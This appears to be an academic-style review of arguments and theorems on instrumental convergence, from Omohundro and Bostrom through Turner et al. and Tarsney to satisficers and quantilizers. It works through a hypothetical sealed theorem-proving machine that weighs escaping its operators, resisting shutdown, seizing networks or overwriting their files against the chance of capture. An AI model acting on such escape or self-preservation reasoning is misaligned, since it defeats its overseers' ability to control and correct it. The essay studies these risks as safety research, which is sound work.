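*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that Omohundro's tactics make no sense for an agent whose goals are entirely about something like chess positions. A chess program searches through a space of moves and positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. Being unplugged is outside that space, and more computing power would only let the program look further ahead within it.

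Omohundro's robot differs because he defined its goal as winning games in the world and gave it actions that affect the world. He also saw that the definition matters, because a robot told to maximise an internal counter of games won can increase the counter without playing chess.

The objection therefore exempts a large class of programs from the argument but doesn't refute it. The many-theorem machine can't form a plan that includes a network connection if it can only write lines of proof. It can form such plans if it can also type commands into an operating system, which scaffolding lets language models do. Developers widen the search space because a system that can act only inside a game isn't very useful.

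### Why care about a goal you are about to lose?

A goal about the world gives an agent a reason to prepare for the future only if the agent judges the future by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent can take the means to a goal while it has that goal, and that once it drops the goal, it can no longer fail at it. They conclude that an agent that drops a goal never neglects the means to a goal it still has.

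A critic on the forum LessWrong adapts one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it, and after a day of painting she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic says her mistake was deciding not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall blue at that moment and was giving up a necessary means to it. Southan replies that because the failure comes after she has dropped the goal, it isn't a failure by the standard of her own goal.

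Another participant helpfully wrote down two rules that an agent might follow:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t}(s_t)\Big]$$

$s_t$ is the state of the world at time *t*. Under the rule on the left, the agent scores every future state by its current goal, $V_{t_0}$. Under the rule on the right, it scores each state $s_t$ by the goal it will have at time *t*.

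Suppose a machine wants to prove theorems and will prove ten a day for the next 50 days. Someone offers it a patch that would make it want to write limericks instead, and it could write 30 a day. If the machine judges the offer by its current goal, refusing is worth 500 theorems and accepting is worth nothing, so it refuses. If it scores each day by the goal it will have that day, and a limerick will count for as much then as a theorem does now, accepting is worth 1,500. As the participant noted, an agent that scores days this way would want to give itself very easy goals immediately.

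Southan says his argument assumes neither rule. He also describes the paper's target as narrow, because AI systems might well preserve their goals for other reasons, such as people building them to care about things as humans do. That seems a fair description of what the paper can establish. An expected-utility maximiser of the usual kind follows the rule on the left and has a reason to protect its goal, but that reason comes from how it evaluates the future, not from rationality alone.

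Extending the timing problem to survival would be harder, and the paper doesn't try to. A switched-off machine has no goals to fail at either. But a climber who wants to reach the summit and unclips her rope halfway up has surely made a mistake about means and ends, even though she won't be alive to fall short of her goal.

### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputes the seemingly obvious claim that resources help with almost any goal. Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but that requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing can't be the baseline, because sometimes doing nothing is the best way to succeed. If Artie will get a job at Princeton as long as he doesn't pester anybody, then doing nothing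 promotes his goal, although it doesn't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal *G* if and only if

$$\Pr(G\mid \varphi)>\Pr(G\mid \psi)$$

Bostrom's claim then needs to specify an alternative to seeking extreme resources. It is plausible that almost any agent would do better by seeking extreme levels of resources *rather than none*, but this is not very frightening, because agents will seldom face only those two options. Sharadin suggests, half in jest, that a universal basic income for AI systems would solve the problem. It would be frightening if agents did better by seeking extreme resources *rather than moderate ones*, but for many goals they wouldn't. A million dollars is no better than one dollar if you want a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, and it gets in the way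 if you want to be middle class.

Sharadin has two replies to the objection that some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, always leave more to do. First, Bostrom never showed that most possible goals are like this. Later theorems on power-seeking are attempts to fill that gap. Second, *having* vast resources is different from *pursuing* them. Sharadin would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not try to make them, since the attempt is difficult and can go badly wrong.

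The many-theorem machine shows how far this second reply holds. The machine expects to prove 1,000 theorems if it stays as it is. Suppose it can ask for a second computer, which would double its output, and its operators agree nine times out of ten and otherwise do nothing. If it asks, it can expect 1,900 theorems. If it tries to seize the large network, it has a one in a thousand chance of proving a million theorems and is deleted otherwise, so it can expect only 1,000. It therefore asks. But if the chance of success rises to one in a hundred, it can expect 10,000 theorems from trying to seize the network, and it does that instead.

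The machine stayed moderate only while it was incompetent. Bostrom accepted that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may often find expansion not worth the effort, and that rivals complicate matters further. He expected expansion to take less effort as technology improved. He thought even an agent that cared only about its home planet might eventually gather resources from elsewhere in the universe, to calculate better uses for the planet and to defend it. Growing competence weakens the gum example less, because that example depends on the goal being easy to satisfy. Whether an agent would ever consider such a goal finished is a separate problem.

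Sharadin's point also has less force against self-protection. When an operator is about to switch a machine off, it either stays on or goes off, and there may be no moderate option that serves the goal equally well. An agent with an unfinished task could have no interest in a second computer and still have a reason to keep the first one running.

### Does an agent need to search everything?

Heylighen disputes the premise that an agent could work out what would help it. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine. Planning in the real world is far harder, because there is no limit to what could happen next. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without first considering everything.

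Heylighen argues that open-ended instrumental goals make the problem worse. An agent that wanted to eliminate every obstacle to paperclip production would face an endless list, including hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. It would need a strategy for each one, and the strategies would interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal would keep out termites but lead to rust. Heylighen concludes that eliminating all obstacles is physically uncomputable, and that instrumental convergence therefore fails.

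An agent can have a reason to remove one obstacle even though, as he rightly says, it could never eliminate all possible obstacles. A shopkeeper locks her door at night without being able to list everything that might ruin her business.

It is easier to see that more computing time would help than to find a good chess move. Suppose the many-theorem machine's log shows that it proved 40 theorems on a day when it ran for eight hours and 80 on a day when it ran for sixteen. It can predict that a full day would yield about 120 without enumerating any possible futures. The estimate could be wrong, perhaps because the easy theorems are running out, but it only needs to be good enough to compare two options. Heylighen himself explains that problem-solvers use rules of thumb to avoid combinatorial explosions, and that extra computing power greatly improves performance on theorem proving, coding and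 chess. "Get more computing time" would therefore be a very good rule of thumb for a theorem-prover.

Planning an escape would take more work than noticing the benefit of expanding. Heylighen's argument does count against the idea that a superintelligent agent could foresee every countermeasure, so it bears on whether a machine would succeed in expanding and how confident it should be beforehand. It doesn't show that the machine would fail to notice the benefit.

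Heylighen has a better argument about language models, which is that they choose steps that are plausible in context, based on the human writing they were trained on, rather than searching for whatever would maximise a goal. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a sensible next step. This is a good reason to doubt the more grotesque scenarios. But people who run out of computing time routinely ask for a bigger server, extend the deadline or leave a job running overnight, and they write about doing so, which means those steps would be plausible for a language model too.

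### Some reason and enough reason

None of the first four premises establishes how strong the agent's reason is. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual argument goes wrong here. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying switched on might help with one and conflict with another. If a robot wants to fetch the coffee and also to respect its owner's wishes, then when its owner tells it to stop, it has a reason to keep going and a reason to stop. We can't predict which it will do without knowing how much weight it gives to each.

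He adds that the argument needs even more support if it is meant to show that a catastrophe would follow. An existential catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including any that involve human welfare. To expect an agent to resist shutdown even when doing so would lead to such a catastrophe, we would have to assume that it cares nothing for those goals or that something else outweighs them.

The weights can be put into the theorem example. Suppose that the machine also dislikes breaking its operators' rules, as much as it would dislike losing *k* theorems. If it tries to leave with probability *p* of success, and its operators delete it if it fails, leaving is better than staying only if

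$$p\times 1{,}000{,}000-k>1{,}000$$

If escape has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, the machine stays when *k* is 9,000 or more. It still isn't contented, because being outside would serve its theorem-proving goal better, but this doesn't give it enough reason to leave. If escape were certain, *k* would have to be at least 999,000 to keep the machine in place. More generally, a large enough prize can outweigh any finite dislike of breaking rules.

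A second goal may therefore need more weight in a strong system than in a weak one. Bostrom feared that an agent's behavior could change sharply as it became more capable. An agent whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people while cooperation produced the most decimals, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more by destroying them. A second goal would postpone this change, and might prevent it if the goal had enough weight or worked as an absolute prohibition.

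Good values alone might not make an AI accept human control, though. Clark argues that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity but might still have reason to weaken people's power to override it. It could make itself indispensable, or influence the few people who control the off switch, without making anyone worse off. This argument applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and expects no benefit from correction. An agent that is unsure what people want could learn something from their decision to switch it off, and under suitable conditions it would prefer to let them do so.

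Clark concedes that, even for the confident agent, knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Sharadin suspects that convergent reasons to seek extreme resources, if there are any, are usually extremely weak. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot can't show how strong the incentive is, because both examples leave out everything else the machine might care about. An operator of the sealed theorem-prover would want to know at least how much the machine expects to gain outside, how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and what it would give up by trying.

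## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

An operator who doesn't know the sealed machine's goal can't work out what it would gain by leaving. Several researchers have tried to get round this by asking which options would be best under most goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" needs a definition. The usual approach is to imagine drawing the machine's utility function at random and to ask how often each option would be the best one.

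Suppose the sealed machine can end up with one of ten outcomes. We draw a utility for each outcome independently, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the machine stays, it gets outcome 1. If it leaves, it gets whichever of the other nine has the highest utility.

If leaving always succeeds, staying is better only when outcome 1 has the highest of the ten utilities. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, so leaving is better for 90% of random goals.

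Now suppose that leaving succeeds with probability *q* and that failure is worth 0, the lowest utility possible. Call the utility of staying *S* and the highest of the other nine utilities *M*. Leaving then has an expected utility of *qM*. Since *S* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, its chance of falling below 0.3 is 30%, its chance of falling below 0.6 is 60%, and so on. The share of goals that favour leaving is therefore just the average value of *qM*. The highest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 9/10 for nine draws, so

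$$\Pr(S<qM)=\mathbb{E}[qM]=\tfrac{9}{10}\,q$$

If the attempt fails half the time, 45% of random goals favour leaving. The goals split evenly when the chance of failure is 4/9, or about 44% (*q* = 5/9). Adding more outcomes outside hardly changes this. With 99 of them, the share of goals that favour leaving is 0.99*q*, and it can never exceed *q*.

The utility assigned to being caught matters much more. Setting it at 0 assumes that every goal ranks being caught as low as any outcome could rank. If being caught is instead an eleventh outcome with its own random utility, averaging 1/2, the share becomes 0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is 70% at even odds and never less than half.

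Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves calculations of this kind to future research, but he writes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. So 45% isn't reassuring. Whether that number describes any real machine depends on assumptions that differ between the published theorems.

### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

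*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves an early set of theorems without drawing goals at random. It models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its options in each region depend on the resources it has allocated there. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

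They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it pays back whatever it uses and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually repays the energy that went into making it. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes something from that region. Their last theorem covers agents that do care about the region. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, *u*⁺ a result it can get with them, and Δ the most that the region's state could matter to it. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

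$$u^{+}-u>\Delta$$

Suppose the sealed many-theorem machine's disk also holds its operators' family photographs. The machine can prove 1,000 theorems in its own memory, or 1,500 if it also uses the space the photographs take up. It will overwrite some of the photographs unless its goal gives losing them at least as much weight as proving 500 more theorems.

The agent weighs gains against scruples as before, but without the risk of failure. It knows what every plan will lead to and picks the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient. They also say that their model handles self-preservation only crudely, because it treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on.

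"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. It wants 1s, and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns everything in that region except perhaps one digit. If it gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there, and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked it as it was would lose out.

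In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that we already knew agents indifferent to humanity would treat it badly. He adds that designers choose the weights, and that if they gave the human region a high one, the agent would move resources into it. This is a good point about resources, but the Bit Universe partly answers it. A high weight gets the inhabitants more 1s whether or not they wanted 1s, so it protects them only if the agent's idea of a good region is close to their own. The theorems don't show how likely that is.

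### Counting options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to stipulate what the agent cares about. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) set out to prove a result about most goals. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning that lists the possible states of the world and the actions available in each. The chance of reaching any next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects when it passes through that state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent.

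They defined the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

*V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a fork between two permanent resting places has a power of 2/3. The sealed machine has a power of 1/2 if it stays inside for good, and 9/10 once it is out with all nine other outcomes open to it.

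The proof that most goals favour the side with more options doesn't require rewards to be drawn uniformly. If staying is best under some goal, swapping the reward for staying with the reward for one fixed outcome outside produces a goal that favours leaving. Different goals produce different swapped goals, so among all the shuffles of a given set of rewards, those that favour staying can't outnumber those that favour leaving. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the side with more options can't lose. With ten different rewards and ten outcomes, staying receives the top reward in a tenth of the shuffles, so leaving is again best in 90% of them.

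The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which these models often represent as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. Shutdown is only one outcome, while an agent that stays on can reach many others, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour dodging the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

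This result applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 looks only one step ahead and gains nothing from options it could use later.

The option that gives more power is not always the better one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move towards greater power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because for the others it is a detour. An operator could make use of this, since a machine that can achieve its goal from where it is may only be delayed by a route through the outside world.

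The theorems' results also depend on how we count outcomes. We chose to give the sealed machine one outcome inside and nine outside. If it could instead choose among ten outcomes inside, and leaving meant giving those up for nine others, only 9 in 19 random goals, or 47%, would favour leaving, even if escape were certain.

### Why power can't rank every choice

Tarsney dropped the step-by-step rewards and used decision trees, which branch at the agent's choices and at chance events until they reach a final outcome. At any point in the tree, the agent can still bring about certain lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

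He also assumed less about how we draw the goal. Relabelling the outcomes must not change the odds, the draw must not rule out any range of goals in advance, and it must have no chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. He then distinguished three strengths of instrumental convergence. Given two options, a random agent might be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one (weak), more likely to choose it (strict), or certain to choose it (absolute). How strong a result he could prove depended on what "a wider range" means:

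| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

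Suppose the operators open a network port and leave the machine free to ignore it. The machine can still reach the ten outcomes inside, and can now reach nine more. For 9 in 19 random goals, the best outcome is one of the new ones, and for the other ten the port makes no difference. If the machine tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it chooses the port 14 times in 19, or 74% of the time. Tarsney makes a similar case for survival. If an agent that survives can choose to do nothing, leaving the world as it would have been without the agent, then surviving takes no options away.

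In the original choice between staying and escaping, however, staying guarantees one outcome. If escape might end in deletion, escaping guarantees no outcome, and none of the four relations ranks either option above the other. Tarsney accepts that such cases are common, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

It is natural to hope for a better measure that could rank every pair of options. Tarsney proved that there isn't one, at least if we assume no more than he does about how the goal is drawn. With ten outcomes, his proof compares these two powers:

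- A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely.
- A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please, and gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0, prefers the veto because it expects 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, and gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, prefers the boost because it expects 3/12 from the boost and 1/9 from the veto. We could draw goals in a way that nearly always produces the first sort of agent, or nearly always the second, without favouring any particular outcome. No single ranking of the two powers is right for both populations, so we have to know something about what an agent wants to predict which power it will choose.

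This problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in its expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks the prediction is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total control. He expects it to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people fall far short of such control and often take great risks to get the power they have.

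In the random-goal calculation, absolute power is worth 1 to every agent that has some outcome with a utility of 1. Suppose a machine can try for absolute power, failure is worth 0, and staying has a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The share of random goals that favour trying then equals the chance of success. If that chance is 1%, the machine would try for power with 1% of random goals, and if it is 99%, with 99% of them.

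An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would go along with whatever another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues claim to have worked out when a power-seeking agent would also disempower others.

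### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires should be treated as a random draw, and asks whether rationality alone would then make some choices more likely than others. He counts an action as convergent if it has more than a 1/*n* chance of being chosen from *n* available actions, which is a very low bar. He finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later, and preserving one's desires, though *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires the last of these. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such.

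Suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, with all four utilities drawn uniformly at random. The coin toss has the highest expected utility only 7 times in 24, or about 29% of the time, rather than a third, because the average of two random numbers is seldom very high. An escape attempt is usually a gamble, so this bias against gambles would count against it, while the extra choices outside confinement would count in its favour.

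Like Sharadin, Gallow distinguishes between a thing being useful to have and an agent pursuing it. Some people have told him that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about its desires.

This reply seems to overlook that greater skill can raise the chance of success without changing what the agent wants. In the calculation for the sealed machine, raising *q* from a half to 1 increases the share of goals that favour leaving from 45% to 90%, while the lottery that produces the goals stays the same.

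Gallow, Turner and Tarsney all find that random goals tend to favour having more choices later. They differ over whether survival and resources usually give an agent more choices. In Turner's models they often do, because shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. Gallow lets the agent care about any way the world could turn out, including what happens after it is gone, and he thinks survival and resources only sometimes bring more choices.

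### Whether trained systems resemble random draws

Thorstad's main objection is that nobody will choose an AI system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues proved that shuffling the rewards of a good reward function produces many bad ones, but developers don't choose reward functions that way. He thinks we learn from this, at most, that developers should use some judgment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but their theorem doesn't establish it.

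As with the informal argument, he thinks that predicting a catastrophe would take much more. He also objects that the theorems use the tools of simple reinforcement learning, which leave little room for moral understanding, to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity. This objection is weaker, because a reward function can represent quite complicated values, including a strong dislike of overpowering anyone, if the states are described in enough detail. Such values are rare in the theorems because the reward functions are drawn at random.

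A weaker version of the lottery might survive the objection. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assumed that training settles how a system behaves in situations it has met, and that every reward function that fits those situations is equally likely. Suppose the sealed machine proved theorems correctly throughout its training but never came across an open network port. On this assumption, we can't infer from its training what it will do with one, so the argument from swapping rewards applies again.

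Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will apply that lesson to an unattended albino snake, because it has learned what theft is. He says that today's models respond to features that familiar and unfamiliar situations share. He seems right that equal likelihood is implausible, but a model can generalise bad habits as easily as good ones. A machine that scored higher in training whenever it found spare processors might well look for some behind the port.

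The original 45% depends heavily on how we draw the utilities. We can keep the nine outcomes outside, the even odds and the value of 0 for failure, and change only the utility of staying. Suppose training has made the machine value staying fairly highly, so that this utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Practically no goals then favour trying to leave, which is worth at most 0.5. If training has instead made the utility of staying equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, 90% of goals favour trying to leave. The 45% described a machine about which we knew nothing. For a trained machine, the figure could be anywhere from about zero to 90%, and the operator can't work it out from any theorem.

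Alexander Turner, the lead author of the 2021 paper, has become more critical of his own result. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Rewards shape a system during training, but the trained system doesn't necessarily aim at reward. In a footnote to a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, he and his colleagues say that a reward function is sometimes a roughly accurate description of a trained agent's goals, as with a chess program rewarded only for winning, and sometimes isn't. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already dropped the assumption that agents act optimally and studied a range of decision-makers,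 including some that learn from experience.

Some of the results don't assume that an agent's values are drawn at random. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's inequality holds for any particular agent whose values we can state. Tarsney's interiority result holds for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Such an agent will take a new position if doing so would let it improve on everything it can do now, in every direction and without giving anything up.

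The one-theorem machine that already has its proof is not a counterexample, because the theorem's condition isn't met when the machine is certain of its best outcome and no other position can improve on it. Machines like this don't appear when we draw ten utilities independently from 0 to 1, because the chance that any two are equal is zero. There is always a single best outcome, and nine times in ten it is outside. But if the machine's goal is to have its proof, and five of the ten outcomes chosen at random include one, then staying includes the proof half the time. In those cases the machine gains nothing by leaving, even if the door is open and nobody is watching.

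## Goals that can be satisfied, and when an agent would stop

Most goals are harder to complete than having a single proof, and agents are rarely certain that they have succeeded. Whether a goal ever leaves an agent at rest depends mainly on four features:

- whether it has an upper limit, beyond which more of the same adds nothing
- whether it has an end date, after which nothing counts
- whether effort or side effects count against it
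- whether it concerns the outside world or only what happens inside the machine

### Limits, deadlines and costs

Suppose a machine expects to achieve $V_{in}$ if it stays and $V_{out}$ if it gets out. If its operators catch it leaving, they wipe the machine and everything it has produced. With a chance of capture *c*, leaving is better only if $(1-c)V_{out}>V_{in}$, or in other words if

$$c<1-\frac{V_{in}}{V_{out}}$$

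Suppose the one-theorem machine already has a proof and would use outside computers only to check and repair it, raising its confidence from 99% to 99.9%. It gains by leaving only if the chance of capture is below about 0.9%. The many-theorem machine expects to find 100 proofs inside and 10,000 outside, so it gains by leaving unless the chance of capture is above 99%. Operators could therefore deter the one-theorem machine by catching one escaper in 50, but even catching 49 in 50 would not deter the many-theorem machine.

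Intermediate goals give a machine some incentive to escape, but it can be small. The machine in the table with a Friday deadline, for example, gains little from escaping because the move would take up most of its week.

| Goal | Expected inside | Expected outside | Leaves if the chance of capture is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theorem | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9% |
| As many theorems as possible by Friday | 100 | 110 | 9% |
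| As many as possible, up to 150 | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| As many as possible | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |

A limited goal therefore weakens the reason to expand without removing it, because an agent can nearly always become a little more certain that it has met the goal. After reaching 99.9% certainty, the one-theorem machine could aim for 99.99%, and then for 99.999%. Each step adds some value, but only a tenth as much as the one before, and all the steps beyond 99.9% together add only 0.001 of a theorem.

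The 0.9% figure also depends on the machine losing its proof when it is caught. If it has already printed the proof and given it to its users, being caught and deleted would not destroy the proof, which is all it cares about. Even a one in a million chance of escaping to check its work would then be worth taking.

A small penalty for effort works better here than a threat. If each round of checking carries a penalty of 0.001 of a theorem, the one-theorem machine will run the first round, which is worth 0.009, but not the second, which is worth 0.0009. A penalty of 0.01 would outweigh everything it could still gain. The many-theorem machine stands to gain 9,900 theorems, so the penalty would have to be about a million times as large to stop it. If the penalty is part of the goal itself, as in "have the proof without much effort", the one-theorem machine is contented in the full sense, since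 nothing outside would serve that goal better.

The designer still has to decide what counts as effort. A machine penalized only for using its own processor time can reduce the penalty by getting somebody else's computer to do the work. Penalizing side effects would cover this, but then the designer has to define which changes in the world count as side effects and what baseline to compare them with.

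Deadlines avoid some of these difficulties because they make later benefits worthless to the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that combines a deadline with a locked room. A human operator sits in the room with the agent and gives it rewards, and the agent cares only about the reward it collects before the door opens. Anything it started outside would have effects too late to change that reward. This works only if the room is sealed, because outside resources would become useful again if the agent could send a message out and get help back before the door opened. An agent with a deadline also has no reason to clean up after itself, so a program it started might still be running after the deadline.

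### Agents that settle for enough

A designer can change how the machine chooses instead of limiting its goal. A satisficing agent accepts any option that is good enough, without looking for the best one. A many-theorem machine with a target of 100 theorems would accept any plan expected to yield at least that many, and staying in its current environment already meets that standard.

In October 2011 the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a satisficer, an agent that aims only for a good enough result, may turn itself into a maximiser. In his example, an agent with a target of nine paperclips in expectation is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Before it reaches that target, it may be able to rewrite its own software. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so the agent can expect at least as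 many paperclips if it becomes one as if it stays a satisficer. If rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out its own plan, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that we should treat satisficers as no less dangerous than maximisers unless we have very carefully ruled out this change.

Readers correctly objected that an agent which expects to reach its target anyway has no reason to change, but one of them also constructed a case in which a satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target, so she expects 8.5 paperclips on average. A maximiser would hold out for ten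 and could expect nine on average. Sally therefore has a reason to become a maximiser before the toss, because doing so would raise her expected total to her target.

Sally could get the same result without rewriting anything if she chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it. Armstrong noted that this does little to defend satisficing, because she would then already be behaving like a maximiser.

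Part of the dispute was about what a satisficer is. Armstrong's agent compares its *expected* utility with a target. Some of his readers had in mind an agent that caps the utility itself, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to it. For a target *N*, the two agents care about different quantities:

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[U],N\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(U,N)\big]$$

The difference is large when the agent considers a long shot. Suppose an escape plan has a one in a million chance of yielding a billion theorems and otherwise yields none. Its expected yield is 1,000, so an agent of the first kind with a target of 100 finds it acceptable. An agent of the second kind values the plan at 0.0001 of a theorem and would much rather stay where it is. But the second agent is still a maximiser, with a limited goal, so it has a reason to become more certain of meeting that goal.

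The more basic problem with the first agent is that we don't know what it will do. Staying and escaping are both good enough, and its definition doesn't determine which it will choose. It may stay, or it may pick whichever option it thinks of first. Requiring it never to let its expected utility fall below the target doesn't help much. As came up in the discussion under Armstrong's post, an agent with that rule could reach its target and then blind itself or switch itself off to avoid receiving any evidence that would lower its expected utility, which wouldn't make it very useful.

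Armstrong's argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. Satisficers don't in general want to become maximisers, but having a target doesn't by itself stop them from becoming or building one. A satisficer might build a helper that gathers resources without limit, then stop once it reaches its own target, leaving the helper running.

In later designs, overshooting a target is as bad as falling short. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* starts with agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. An agent that aims for an expected 100 theorems would reject a plan that is sure to yield 10,000. But a 1% chance of 10,000 and a 99% chance of none also averages 100, so the agent needs another rule to steer it away from that gamble.

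### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with such a rule and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The agent starts with a base distribution γ, which assigns a probability to each possible action. These probabilities might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws one of those actions at random.

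Suppose the sealed machine's operators collect a million plans that a human mathematician might follow on that computer. One plan includes breaking out and is expected to produce the most theorems, so a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100,000 plans, so it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing the breakout. The quantilizer loses most of the benefit of escaping, but it still does better than a mathematician who picks plans without ranking them.

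The general guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. Cutting the list to its top fraction *q* can make any given action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So for any kind of harm *h* that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[h]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designer can rely on this limit without knowing what the harm is or how to measure it, but must know that the base distribution is very safe, because ten times a large risk may be intolerable.

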